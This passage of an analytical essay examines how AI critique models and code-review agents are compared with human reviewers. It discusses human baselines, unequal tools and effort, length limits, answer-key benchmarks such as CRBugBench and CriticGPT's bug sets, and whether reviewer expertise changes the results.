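The human figure is also less certain, with a 95% interval from 0% to 7.7%. A model did the matching, and the researchers checked its accuracy only on pairs that included at least one model-written criticism, so they had to assume it was equally accurate on pairs written by two people. Even so, the interval for models starts at 16.2%, well above the top of the human interval.

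Kim and colleagues also compared what an author would get from different panels, using the 53 papers that had three reviews of each kind. They counted the fully good criticisms that nobody else on the panel had made.

| Panel | Criticisms per paper | Fully good and made by one reviewer only | Not fully good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | 25.8 | 3.9 | 14.6 |
| Two people, one model | 21.4 | 3.9 | 11.5 |
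| One person, two models | 17.1 | 3.5 | 8.4 |
| Three models | 12.7 | 1.8 | 5.2 |

Three people gave the author more than twice as many of these criticisms as three models did. However, this count leaves out any good point that more than one reviewer made, even though the author still learns about the problem. If every shared point came from exactly two reviewers, counting it once would give about 7.6 good points for the people and 4.7 for the models, which reduces the people's lead to about 1.6 to 1.

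Pooling reviews also increases the number of bad points. An author with three human reviews had to read nearly 15 criticisms that failed at least one of the tests, about three times as many as with reviews from three models. Someone would have to sort through them before a pooled human critique could be compared fairly with a model's on precision.

The scientists rated 63.5% of the models' correct criticisms as highly significant when a person had made the same criticism, and 57.6% when no person had. Reviewers may agree partly because they have found the main problem, so agreement isn't always a waste. A panel of people can also miss problems. About a quarter of the models' criticisms appeared in none of the human reviews, and 82% of these were correct.

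### Objections to so high a bar

Strong human baselines are expensive. Jaffe and Sherburn put the average human attempt at $9,123, including pay at $119 an hour, and the average attempt by Opus 5.5 at $282. If each of the 24 experts made one attempt, the human baseline cost roughly $220,000 for eight tasks. Most researchers who study critique couldn't afford this for hundreds of items, but they could hire experts for a small sample and use cheaper reviewers for the rest. Those who can't afford even that can still publish a comparison with contractors, as long as they limit their claim to contractors.

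The price difference also makes a win harder to interpret. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that the models might do much better if as much money were spent on them as on the experts. A comparison meant to show the most that people can do may therefore understate the most that a model can do.

Small samples are a more serious difficulty, because the baseline depends on how many people the researchers test. If people's scores follow a bell curve, the best of two will on average be 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, the best of three 0.85 and the best of ten 1.54. "The best human" therefore means little unless the researchers report how many people they tested. The top scorer on a single attempt may also have been lucky. Researchers can deal with this by choosing the best critic on one set of items and testing that person on another. The teaching assistant who averaged 9.63 did so over 30 answers,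 so luck is a less likely explanation than it would be for a single excellent review.

The last objection is that hardly anyone could employ the best human critic. A university with hundreds of students on a course can't have its best teaching assistant answer all of them within seconds at any hour. Chen and colleagues argue that a model doesn't have to match the best person to be useful. In their study, 79% of the model's feedback scored 8 or more out of 10, compared with 62% of the assistants'. A student is also more likely to get the average assistant than the best one. Likewise, a journal editor takes whichever reviewers agree.

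This is a good reason not to use the best human as the baseline when deciding whether to deploy a model. But the claim that models surpass people would still be false if even a few people could do better. A company can also benefit from its best critics without employing them at scale. It could have them spend a week checking a small random sample of the answers that its contractors and its critic model had both passed. If they found serious flaws, the company would know that people can still see problems that its usual checks miss.

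## The case for equal conditions

The argument for equal conditions is that a gap in scores shows a gap in ability only if the person and the model had the same task, tools and rules about what to hand in. Recruiting better critics doesn't make up for a difference in these conditions. Suppose a model finds more bugs than an expert, but the model could run the program while the expert only had a printout. A manager could use this result to choose between the two arrangements, but not to decide which is the better critic, because the expert might have caught the same bugs by running the program.

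Equal conditions are a separate requirement from expertise. Researchers who treat a model and a group of crowdworkers exactly alike still learn only how the model compares with crowdworkers.

### Performance and competence

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) bases the argument on a distinction that Noam Chomsky introduced into linguistics. Competence is what someone knows, and performance is what they do when they have to show it. A native English speaker who accidentally says "swimmed" still knows the past tense of "swim", whereas someone who speaks only English and can't follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks the knowledge.

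Psychologists rely on this distinction when they study minds that can't answer questions. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they may just have poor control of their hands. When babies watched puppet shows instead, they stared longer at objects that floated without support, which suggests that they did know about gravity. A chimpanzee might fail to speak only because it has the wrong vocal tract, so researchers tried to teach one, Nim Chimpsky, American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which confirmed a difference between chimpanzees and humans.

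Firestone gives three guidelines for comparing people with machines: put human-like limits on the machine, put machine-like limits on the people, or adapt the task to each side. The last one means equal conditions need not be identical. The chimpanzee Nim signed where a child would have spoken, which made the comparison fairer. Likewise, a model may work best from a paper's plain text while a person wants the typeset pages. Giving each the version that suits it is fair, as long as both versions contain the same information.

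Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, turned these ideas into instructions for machine-learning researchers. Researchers should first list what the task demands of people, such as memory or attention, and what people bring to it, such as reading ability and experience of the world. They should then give both sides the same items or, if that is impossible, items matched on their main features. Finally, they should run the human side like a psychology experiment, with a pilot, a random order of items, a suitable number of participants from outside the research team, and a report of how much the participants' scores varied. Researchers have often ignored these modest requirements. Cowley and colleagues mention a study in which researchers claimed that an image classifier exceeded human performance after testing only one person.

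They suggest that researchers consider dropping items that people may find too difficult or frustrating, because participants who give up produce bad data. This would be risky in a test of critics, because a model might have an advantage on bugs that almost nobody can find, and dropping those bugs would hide it. Shorter sessions would deal with the frustration without changing the test.

### Tools

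In the CriticGPT study, the contractors could run the code, while CriticGPT could only read it. Unequal conditions undermine a result only when they favor the winner, and these favored the contractors, who lost. The inequality therefore makes CriticGPT's win more convincing.

In the study of *Nature*-family papers, the tools probably did favor the winner. Kim and colleagues let the models open the authors' code, which came with about three-quarters of the papers and in one case ran to more than 8,000 files. The journals' reviewers may have been able to open the code too, but many reviewers seem not to. One scientist who rated the reviews was impressed that a model had read the code, and wrote that doing so regularly would take too much time. In Firestone's terms, this is a difference in performance, because a reviewer who never opened the code might have found the bug if she had.

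An invented example shows why it is hard to say how much of a lead comes from the tools.

| | Without the code | With the code |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers find | 40% of flaws | 55% |
| Model finds | 50% | 60% |

The model leads by 20 points if it has the code and the reviewers don't. Taking the code away from the model reduces the lead to 10 points, while letting the model keep it and making the reviewers open it too reduces the lead to 5. Both changes make the conditions equal, but the results differ because the code helps people more than it helps the model. A researcher who can run only one of these comparisons should choose the one closer to how people and models would work in practice.

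Kim and colleagues could get a rough estimate from the data they already have. Each of the models' criticisms lists where its evidence came from, so they could leave out those that depend on the code and compare the rest. The estimate would underrate the models, because they would have used their five points differently without the code.

The models also had the advantage of hindsight. The journals published the papers between January 2020 and October 2025, and the models reviewed the original manuscripts afterwards. The researchers blocked the publishers' websites so that the models couldn't look up the final papers or the reviews. Even so, the scientists complained in nine comments that a model had cited evidence from after the manuscript appeared. The models may also have seen some of the published papers in training, including changes that the human reviewers had asked for.

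Reviewers who have a tool may rarely use it. The coding agents that Yang and colleagues tested could run the program under review, but Claude Opus 5 did so in only 9.7% of its turns and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.9%. Instructions that encouraged the agents to explore improved their bug detection by up to 5.8% and raised the cost by about 10%. Instructions probably matter for people too. A contractor told that she may run the code will run it less often than one told that she should. Researchers who spend weeks refining a model's prompt but give people a single paragraph of instructions have not treated the two sides equally, even if both have the same tools.

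### Attempts and effort

In the CriticGPT study, the model also made 28 attempts at each critique, while the human made one. CriticGPT first wrote four openings, each required to quote a piece of the code and comment on it. A scoring model kept the best two, and CriticGPT extended each in four ways with a further comment. This selection and extension was repeated twice more, giving 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques of different lengths.

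Choosing among so many candidates can help a lot. If the quality of independent drafts follows a bell curve, the best of 28 is on average about 2.0 standard deviations better than a typical draft. A scoring model can't identify the best draft reliably, though. If its scores have a correlation of r with the judges' ratings, the expected gain is about

r × 2.0 standard deviations

With a correlation of 0.5, the gain would be one standard deviation. It would be smaller for CriticGPT, because many of the 28 candidates shared their first comments.

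A defender of the study could answer that people also write drafts. A contractor who spends 50 minutes on a critique presumably considers many complaints and drops some, so a single model draft may not be equivalent to her critique. Nobody knows how many drafts would be. It would be cleaner to collect critiques from several contractors and have the same scoring model choose one, so that both sides go through the same selection.

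The published win rates roughly indicate how much the extra help mattered. On ChatGPT's natural mistakes, CriticGPT beat the contractors and ordinary ChatGPT by almost the same margin. ChatGPT and the contractors were therefore roughly level, and CriticGPT's lead over people on these bugs came from its special training and its search. McAleese and colleagues report that without the search, CriticGPT was more cautious and could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT, so the search probably contributed a good part of the lead. The search can't explain the whole lead on the inserted bugs, because ordinary ChatGPT also beat the contractors there.

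Human and model effort have no natural common unit. Yang and colleagues found that letting a model reason for longer could raise the share of bugs it caught from 36% to 57%, at 23 times the cost. Either setting could be matched to a human reviewer, depending on whether researchers equalise money, hours or something else. They can avoid the choice by reporting the model's score at several settings, along with the cost of each.

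### Length

Models tend to write long lists of points unless their length is limited. *GOODPOINT* (Mun, Jung and colleagues, 2026) studied feedback on papers submitted to ICLR, a large AI conference. The average human review contained 5.66 separate points, compared with 20.72 for GPT-5.2 and 20.85 for Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

A little algebra shows why longer lists tend to gain recall and lose precision. Suppose that a paper has N flaws and that the k-th point on a critic's list has a probability p_k of naming a real flaw that the list hasn't named yet. After n points, the critic can expect

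recall = (p_1 + … + p_n) / N

precision = (p_1 + … + p_n) / n

Adding a point to a critique can raise recall but can't lower it. It lowers precision, however, if it is less likely to be right than the average point before it, as happens when a critic starts with the points it is most sure of. In the invented example below, a model lists 20 points about a paper with ten flaws, starting with the surest.

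| Points counted | Real flaws named, on average | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 5 | 3.0 | 60% | 30% |
| First 10 | 4.0 | 40% | 40% |
| All 20 | 4.5 | 22.5% | 45% |
| 5 drawn at random from the 20 | 1.1 | 22.5% | 11% |

A person who made five points, three of them right, would do exactly as well as this model does with its first five. If researchers compared her five points with all 20 of the model's, the model would have higher recall but much lower precision, even though neither is the better critic.

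Researchers commonly correct for this in two ways. They can tell the critic to stop at a fixed number of points, as Kim and colleagues did with the models, or they can let it write freely and score a fixed number drawn at random, as Mun and colleagues did. The two corrections give very different results, as the last row of the table shows. A random draw removes the advantage in recall that comes from length, but its expected precision is the same as that of the whole list, so weak points that a model would have left out if given a limit still lower its score.

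This matters for one claim in *GOODPOINT*. Mun and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3-8B that makes about four points per paper, and report that its precision (13.8%) exceeds GPT-5.2's (13.0%). They count a point as right only if it matches a criticism that several human reviewers raised and that the paper's authors accepted and acted on. But they scored only five of GPT-5.2's points, a random quarter of its list, while they usually scored every point the small model chose to make. If each model had chosen its best five, GPT-5.2 might well have scored higher.

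A limit works better if the critic is told about it in advance, but it can also hide what a thorough critic can find. The benchmark that Kim and colleagues built from their data includes reviews of different lengths by the same models. Recall here is the share of good human criticisms that the model also made, and a model classified which points were good.

| System and model | Limit | Points per paper | Precision | Recall |
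|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMU Paper Reviewer, GPT-5.4 | 5 | 3.6 | 93.8% | 26.6% |
| CMU Paper Reviewer, GPT-5.4 | 15 | 7.4 | 95.5% | 42.3% |
| CMU Paper Reviewer, Claude Opus 4.7 | 5 | 4.7 | 71.5% | 39.0% |
| OpenAIReview, Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 18.6 | 57.6% | 41.0% |

With the higher limit, GPT-5.4 made twice as many criticisms and its precision didn't fall, so the limit of five had excluded some good ones. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote four times as much, but its recall barely rose and its precision fell by 14 points. The two Claude rows come from different systems, so they differ in more than length. Still, the same limit can be too low for one model and about right for another.

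None of this makes the *Nature*-family comparison equal, because only the models were limited to five criticisms. Kim and colleagues argue that averaging the scores paper by paper removes the asymmetry. Averaging stops a review with 72 points from counting for more than one with seven, but minor points still lower a human reviewer's average. To remove that difference, researchers would have to ask people for their five most important criticisms too, or let the model write as many as the person did. Where critics rank their own points, researchers can also report results for each number of top-ranked points and let readers choose which to compare.

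### When the human critic uses AI

Researchers also have to decide whether the human reviewers may use chatbots. They can ban them, as Jaffe and Sherburn did for the design and interpretation of experiments in TasteVal. A ban suits a study of what people can do by themselves, but allowing chatbots makes more sense if the study is about current practice and the reviewers already work with them.

Allowing people to use a model's review can change the kind of critique they produce. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), which Yang and colleagues cite, describes a controlled experiment in which 29 developers reviewed programs where the researchers had planted problems. Some reviews started from scratch, some from a ChatGPT review, and some from a correct list of every planted problem, which the researchers passed off as automatically generated.

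The developers kept 89% of the issues ChatGPT had raised. With its help, they found more minor problems than they did alone, but no more severe ones. According to the summary by Yang and colleagues, the help didn't save time or make the developers more confident, and it drew their attention towards the places the model had pointed out. With 29 people, the experiment could have missed a modest effect on severe problems, and current models would probably give the developers a better list to start from. But the developers' tendency to keep most of what they were given is a problem for any baseline that allows AI.

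The earlier example of twenty programs shows how much the result depends on what people add to the model's critique. The model found 50% of the flaws and the contractor 30%. Suppose the contractor now starts from the model's list and keeps 89% of its correct points, which gives 44.5%. If he also searches for flaws as well as he did before, and finds them independently of the model, his total is 1 − (0.555 × 0.7), or about 61%. If he does no searching of his own, his total stays at 44.5%, and a study would report that the model beats people even though the human critique was just the model's list with some correct points removed.

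Undetected use is worse, because readers can't allow for it. Let W be the model's win rate against people who work alone, and suppose that a share u of the human critiques are secretly the model's own work. The model should win half of the comparisons with itself, so the measured win rate is

(1 − u)W + u/2

If the model's true win rate is 70% and three in ten people secretly use the same model to write their critiques, researchers will measure 64%. If the true win rate is 40%, they will measure 43%. Cheating therefore makes both a lead and a deficit look smaller. It could also reverse the result if people use a better model than the one under test.

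Old reviews may have this problem too. Some of the *Nature*-family reviews date from before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, but others are recent enough that a reviewer could have used it. Kim and colleagues could look for signs of chatbot use by comparing the two periods. If reviewers had begun to rely on chatbots, human and model reviews should overlap more on the later papers.

### What reporting standards ask

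Under the STREAM standard by McCaslin and colleagues, a report should give details of the human baseline and explain how researchers got the best performance out of the model. If there is no human baseline, the report should explain why and offer another point of comparison. STREAM covers only the quality of the reporting, so a company could fully describe a very unfair comparison and still meet the standard.

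*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM, which all three authors had helped to write, to the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one of the reports met 16 of 23 criteria in part or in full, but none gave full details of how the company had prompted and equipped its model.

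The Gemini report also had no human scores, so Reed and colleagues added some from other publications. Gemini outscored the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. Reed and colleagues point out that on one of these tests, which covers fixing problems in virology experiments, the experts had to identify every correct answer to each question, while Gemini had to pick only one.

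On the virology test, o3 scored 59% when it had to pick one answer and 44% when it had to find all the correct ones. The older o1 scored 59% and 35%. The questions differed slightly between the two versions, so the format may not account for the whole drop. But a drop of 15 or 24 points is large enough to move a model from above the experts' score to below it.

Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, make similar demands of AI research in general. They argue that claims of "super-human" performance often rest on human baselines that are neither rigorous nor well documented. They reviewed more than 100 published baselines and found shortcomings, and they give a checklist of recommendations for designing, running and reporting a baseline.

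A useful report on critiques would also have to state how many drafts were written for each submission, whether either side had a length limit, whether the people could use AI, and how the researchers checked whether they did. One paragraph is enough to record these details, which are almost impossible to reconstruct later.

### When unequal conditions are the right ones

Someone choosing a reviewer can reasonably object to equal conditions. If a model can read thousands of code files overnight and a professor won't, that is a good reason to use the model, and withholding the files would make the test fairer but less useful. Similarly, a company that plans to run a critic with a search over 28 candidate drafts should test it with that search.

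Even researchers who ask for fair comparisons allow the conditions to depend on the question being asked. Firestone wants to know whether minds and machines work alike, and separates that from the engineering goal of building machines that perform well. Cowley and colleagues usually want to protect people from fatigue during a test, but accept it as part of the comparison when the question is whether a machine does better at tiring work.

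The line between ability and circumstance also isn't always clear. Reading speed could be a mere constraint, like a baby's clumsy hands, or part of what makes a good reviewer. A researcher who slows the model down to human speed has ruled out the second possibility before the test begins. Firestone acknowledges that the distinction's theoretical status is still disputed, although it has been useful in practice.

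But a manager who tests only the unequal arrangement can miss a cheaper improvement. In the invented example with the code, she would see the model beat her reviewers by 20 points without learning that telling them to open the code would close 15 points of that gap.

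## The case for scoring against known errors

Even under equal conditions, a judge still has to decide which of two critiques is better, and judges often disagree. On the fourth view, researchers should remove most of the need for that judgment by starting with work whose errors are beyond dispute, because a program gave the wrong answer or its developers later fixed the fault, and counting how many of those errors each critic reports. Critics then get no credit for polish or for making the same remarks as a human reviewer.

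Saunders and colleagues used the purest version of this method on some artificial tasks. In one, a model added two six-digit numbers, and a critique had to name a wrong digit and give the right one. A program could check every critique, so the researchers needed no judges. Hardly any work that people want reviewed can be checked this way, so researchers who study realistic work need some other record of where the errors are.

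### Human comments as an answer key

Many tests of code review take the comments human reviewers left on old changes and score a model by how many it reproduces. Yang and colleagues object that some of these comments are nitpicks that developers accepted for social reasons, so a model loses marks for sensibly leaving them out. Reviewers also miss real problems, and a model that reports one of these gets no credit.

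Human reviewers miss many valid issues. In *AACR-Bench*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) took 200 code changes from 50 popular projects, in which human reviewers had raised 391 issues. Six language models then reviewed the same changes, and 80 software engineers checked the results, which added 1,114 valid issues. If only the original 391 counted as correct, a critic that reported all 1,505 would have a precision of 26%.

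The longer list is also biased. The original reviewers would score 26% on it, because models supplied the other 74% of the answers. All five models that the researchers later tested had helped write the list. As Yang and colleagues point out, adding models' findings can't show how models do on bugs they miss.

Human comments also mix the fault with the reviewer's preferred remedy. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) turned human comments into executable tests. A coding agent revises the program as the critic's review suggests, and the critic succeeds if the revised program passes, so the review's wording doesn't have to match the human comment's. But in one case, a reviewer had objected to a database field with a 200-character limit and asked for a type without one. The AI reviewer Claude Code noticed the same limit and suggested raising it, which was a worse remedy.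 Although it had found the fault, it failed because the test checked for the type the reviewer wanted.

Scoring critiques against bugs that did real damage avoids some of these arguments. *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (2025) reports that preventable low-level faults caused 30% of one company's severe incidents in 2022, where "severe" means losses of at least $350,000. Managers there would surely care more about how many such faults a critic catches than about how closely it agrees with their engineers. The study therefore uses a measure from the CriticGPT paper and checks whether a critique names a particular known bug.

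### How CRBugBench collects its bugs

CRBugBench, which Yang and colleagues published in October 2026, applies this idea on a larger scale. The results for Claude Opus 5 given earlier come from it. Half of its open-source bugs are ones that reviewers caught before the project accepted the change. The researchers began with 1.4 million review discussions. They removed comments that came from bots, were very short or had been rejected, and sampled about 90 discussions from each project. A model then discarded anything that wasn't about a bug, such as remarks on style or naming, which left 865 bugs.

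The other half got past the reviewers. To find these, the researchers took changes that fixed a reported bug and looked up which earlier change had last touched the lines that the fix replaced. That earlier change probably introduced the bug, but it may only have tidied the code, so a model checked each pairing of fix and earlier change. This left 689 bugs. Because the researchers kept the cases in which one earlier change accounted for most of the repaired lines, the set probably contains too few bugs that arose from several changes.

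They then drew 500 bugs of each kind from 98 open-source projects, and used the same method to collect 800 more from two private repositories at one large company. An agent gets the project as it stood at the time, with all later history deleted. Nobody tells the agent there is a bug. The panel of three models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Flash) votes on whether any of the agent's top five comments matches the known bug.

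Even these errors are open to some dispute. The researchers checked 40 of the bugs by hand and judged that 37 were real and detectable from the information available. If the same proportion holds for the full set and the other 7.5% are impossible to get right, a perfect critic would score about 92%.

The best agent's 71.9% on the open-source bugs is the average of the two scores given earlier, 79.6% on bugs that reviewers had caught and 64.2% on bugs found only later. These scores depend on the limit of five comments, since the agent's first comment alone found 48.3% and 36.2%, respectively.

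An answer key also helps researchers see where critics go wrong, which a judge's preference between two critiques would not reveal. The agents opened the file that contained the bug in 95.6% of runs and commented on that file in 80.2%, but they identified the bug in only 56.2%. They were much better at finding the right file than at working out what was wrong in it. In one case every model approved a faulty condition, apparently because a note in the code and the description of the change both said what it was supposed to do.

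The agents did up to 25.5% worse on private code than on open-source code. In the private code, 22.8% of the bugs were visible in the changed lines themselves, compared with 46.1% of the open-source bugs, but Yang and colleagues estimate that this difference explains only a fifth of the drop. The private projects also demand more specialised knowledge, and the models can't have seen the code in training.

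### The human score hidden in the sample

A chart in the CRBugBench paper compares three detection rates: 50% for human reviewers, 71.9% for the best agent and 82.1% for the two combined. The human rate follows from how the benchmark was built, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Half of the bugs had to be caught by a reviewer to be included, and the other half had to escape review. Reviewers score 100% on the first half and 0% on the second, which averages to 50% however good they are, so the 22-point gap between them and the agent is not a measured difference in ability. The combined rate also depends on this design, because it averages the reviewers' guaranteed 100% on the first half with the agent's 64.2% on the second.

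A different mix of the same bugs would change the ranking:

| Bugs caught by reviewers / missed by them | Reviewers | Best agent | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 / 800 | 20% | 67.3% | 71.4% |
| 500 / 500 (CRBugBench) | 50% | 71.9% | 82.1% |
| 800 / 200 | 80% | 76.5% | 92.8% |

In the last row the people win, although the agent is no worse at finding either kind of bug.

Yang and colleagues also saw similar numbers of the two kinds while building the benchmark (49.7% and 50.3%). This is weak evidence that reviewers catch half of all bugs, because the two kinds went through different filters, with different limits on how many could come from each project, and both exclude bugs that nobody reported.

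The same problem affects Yang and colleagues' more specific finding that people are better than agents at catching problems that make code hard to maintain, and worse at catching severe bugs. A bug that escaped review enters the benchmark only if someone later reported and fixed it. People are more likely to do that for a severe bug, so severe bugs may be over-represented among the ones that reviewers missed. This could explain part of the apparent human weakness.

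It is also hard to say whether 79.6% is a good score on the bugs that reviewers caught. The original reviewers score 100% by definition, but a second reviewer looking at the same change would miss some of those bugs and might well do worse than the agent. Nor can we tell whether human scores would also fall on private code, because the original reviewers' score depends only on how the bugs were sampled. Researchers could answer both questions by asking new reviewers to go through a few hundred of the same changes.

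### Who had already found or missed the bugs

In the CriticGPT study, McAleese and colleagues compared the model's critiques with those of contractors other than those who had first noticed or planted the bugs. The selection of bugs could still favor either the model or the humans.

A contractor had already noticed each of the natural bugs, so that set couldn't include mistakes that contractors never notice, which are the ones OpenAI most needs a critic to catch. McAleese and colleagues asked the contractors who planted the other bugs to make them subtle and to check that a model critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts.

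Suppose contractors catch 50% of the bugs in one half of a set and 10% in the other half. A model catches 90% of the bugs in a different half and 30% of the rest, and the bugs that are hard for the model are no more likely than the others to be hard for people. The model's lead then depends on which bugs the researchers keep for the comparison.

| Bugs kept | New contractor finds | Model finds | Model's lead |
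|---|---|---|---|
| All | 30% | 60% | 30 points |
| Those another contractor caught | 43% | 60% | 17 points |
| Those another contractor missed | 24% | 60% | 36 points |
| Those the model missed at least once in three attempts | 30% | 43% | 13 points |

Real bugs that are hard for people are often hard for models too, so the effects are probably smaller than this. But the selection of natural bugs in the CriticGPT study clearly favored people, and judges still preferred the model's critiques, which makes that result more convincing.

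It is harder to say whether the inserted bugs favored people or models. The check against a model critic favored people, though McAleese and colleagues did not strictly enforce it. But the contractors were trying to hide the bugs from a reader, and a bug that looks subtle to a person may be obvious to a model. CriticGPT also had an advantage on this set because most of its training data contained bugs inserted in the same way. It even learned to leave out many types of error that were rarer among inserted bugs. This is a reason to give the natural bugs more weight when judging CriticGPT.

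Researchers who test models on language tasks have had the same difficulty. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used 18 different models to filter out easy test items. The ranking of the tested models could change with the model that did the filtering. The filter also kept too many items on which human annotators disagreed, which would be a serious fault in a set of errors that are supposed to be settled. In smaller experiments on questions that people had written to defeat a particular model, that model was disadvantaged most. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) calls absolute scores on such test sets meaningless as measures of what a model can do. By that argument, the share of inserted bugs that CriticGPT caught is weak evidence of how many it would catch in ordinary code.

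Saunders and colleagues also favored people by comparing helpfulness only on answers in which a person had found a flaw. In a separate experiment of theirs, contractors working alone found something to criticise in 54% of the model's summaries, and those who saw the model's critiques did so in 78%. Keeping only the summaries that the first group criticised would leave out many of those on which the model had the most to add. However, there was a good reason for the filter, because the model had to write a critique even of a perfect summary, and that critique could only be wrong.

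The selection of known errors can also favor models. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 discard bugs that it classified as not preventable by a more careful review. They acknowledge that this may have removed some bugs that a human reviewer would catch.

One way to avoid these problems is to identify errors without relying on the judgment of people or a critic model. McAleese and colleagues tried this with programming-contest problems, using automatic tests to determine whether solutions worked. Contractors saw one working and one failing solution and had 20 minutes to pick the working one without running the code. Critiques from an early model did not help them significantly. The experiment didn't compare people with models as critics, and it used very hard problems and only one critique per solution. Still, the result suggests that a critic's success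 on bugs that people have noticed or planted may not carry over to other bugs.

### What the answer key leaves out

Scoring against known errors gives no credit for a valid new finding. In Saunders and colleagues' experiment with misleading summaries, contractors working alone made an average, per summary, of 0.18 valid criticisms unrelated to the planted flaw, and those with the model's help made 0.24. The difference is too small to mean much, but a count of planted flaws would have left out all of these criticisms.

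False alarms are the opposite problem. Claude Opus 5 made about six comments per review in CRBugBench, and each review had one known bug. The other comments could be excellent or worthless without affecting the score. When the researchers asked for a more comprehensive review, the number of comments rose by about 60%, while the share of bugs caught in the top five hardly changed. A developer who had to read the extra comments would notice the difference, but the benchmark doesn't measure it.

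Researchers can also test for false alarms by including work that has nothing wrong with it. *SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) separates changes in which reviewers asked for some revision from "clean" ones in which they asked for none. Any problem that a critic reports in a clean change is a suspected false alarm, though it may be a real problem that the reviewers didn't mention. In *AACR-Bench*, models added more than five valid issues per change to those the reviewers had raised. As a precaution, Zeng and colleagues searched for issues that their reviewers might have missed.

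The alternative is to judge the remaining comments one by one. Pereira and colleagues give each critic two scores, the share of known bugs that it finds and the share of its comments that are useful, whether or not they concern the known bug. The two can be far apart. Google's Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1% of the known bugs, but 78.0% of its comments were useful. The best systems found about a third of the bugs. (They had no tools for exploring the project, so this isn't comparable with the 71.9% in CRBugBench.)

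The second score brings back the disagreement that an answer key was supposed to avoid. When three models scored the same comments, GPT-5.4 gave all nine systems a higher usefulness score than either of the other judges did. Three experienced developers also disagreed when they sorted 60 comments into hits on the known bug, other valid suggestions and noise. Agreement between pairs of developers ranged from 0.48 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect.

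Some of the most valuable criticism is a matter of judgement. Zeng and colleagues include requests to rename or reorganise code in their answer key, since much of what reviewers ask for is meant to make a program easier to maintain. But two good engineers can disagree about whether a function is too long, and running the code won't show which of them is right. Yang and colleagues limit their benchmark to bugs for this reason and leave the more subjective side of reviewing to people. Journal editors are less able to exclude such judgements, because they need to know whether a paper's findings are important as well as correct.

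## Does expertise change the result?

McAleese and colleagues thought their contractors lost to CriticGPT partly because they lacked domain knowledge. Experts would presumably have done better, but they would have to do much better to reverse the result. CriticGPT won 62.8% of the comparisons on ChatGPT's natural mistakes. If the judges had cared only about which critique named the bug, as in the earlier example of twenty programs, this would mean that CriticGPT found about 26 percentage points more of the bugs than the contractors did, and experts would have to close that gap to draw level. On the inserted bugs, where CriticGPT won over 80% of the time, the gap would be more than 60 points. Judges also care about other things, so these numbers are only a rough guide to how much better experts would have to be.

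Expertise can mean general skill, subject knowledge, project knowledge or training in reviewing. Suppose a hospital's program calculates drug doses. A good programmer with no medical training can see that the program skips the last patient on the list. It takes a pharmacist to see that the formula is wrong for children, and only someone who has worked on the program will know that another file stores patients' weights in pounds. A person trained in reviewing might find more errors of all three kinds by checking every input in turn. An expert may have only some of these strengths, so researchers who recruit "experts" need to say which kinds they were looking for.

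### Years of experience

Experience is a poor guide to who will be a good critic. In one study from *Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection of Software Vulnerabilities*, a dissertation from the University of California, Berkeley, 30 hired developers looked for security flaws in a web application with seven known flaws. Nobody found all seven. Some developers did much better than others, but their performance wasn't correlated with either experience or education. Those who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so some of the difference may have come from how willing they were to report a flaw.

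With only 30 people, the study would probably have missed a modest effect of experience, because a correlation would have to be about 0.36 or higher to be statistically significant.

A much larger study of journal reviewers had a similar result. *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers to Subsequent Review Quality* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) surveyed 306 reviewers for a specialist medical journal about their academic rank, their training in statistics and in appraising research, and whether they led a funded project. The journal's editors rated each of the 2,856 reviews these reviewers wrote over four years. According to *Peer Review: Publication's Gold Standard*, an overview of the subject, the researchers could identify no type of formal training or experience that predicted how well someone reviewed.

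The survey result doesn't mean that anyone could have done the job. The survey covered only experienced reviewers whom a journal had already chosen, and differences within such a group are weak evidence of how its members would compare with crowdworkers. Similarly, height may not predict scoring very well among professional basketball players, even though most people are too short to play professionally. The editors also rated each review as a whole and didn't count how many errors the reviewer had found.

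Other research partly conflicts with this. *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* cites data showing that reviewers with a background in statistics or epidemiology get higher ratings from editors. This would make sense for medical papers, where many serious errors are in the study design or analysis. Such a background is also a more specific qualification than seniority.

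### Knowing the subject

The clearest evidence on subject knowledge comes from *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021), an experiment with planted security flaws. The researchers recruited 146 people online, most of them working in software, and asked them to review about 140 lines of code for managing employees' holidays. They did not tell participants at first that the study was about security.

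Each participant got one of two versions of the code. The basic mistake, trusting user input, was the same in both, and so was the principle for fixing it. In the first version, the program pasted whatever a user typed straight into a database command, so an attacker could type part of a command instead of an ordinary entry. This flaw is called SQL injection, and it appears in textbooks and jokes. In the second version, the program accepted a quantity without checking it, so a user could gain by entering a negative number, but there is no famous attack associated with this flaw.

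Of the 80 people given the SQL injection, 52 found it (65%). Of the 66 given the unchecked quantity, 14 did (21%). Much of the skill in finding security flaws may come from having seen the same kind of flaw before. But this comparison is between two flaws rather than two groups of people, so the SQL injection may just have been easier to see on the page.

All the participants also had an ordinary programming bug in their code, and about half of them found it. Those who did were not significantly more likely to find the security flaw. A generally competent reviewer can still miss a whole category of errors, so people who count as experts on one error set might not be experts on another.

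#### Knowledge and attention

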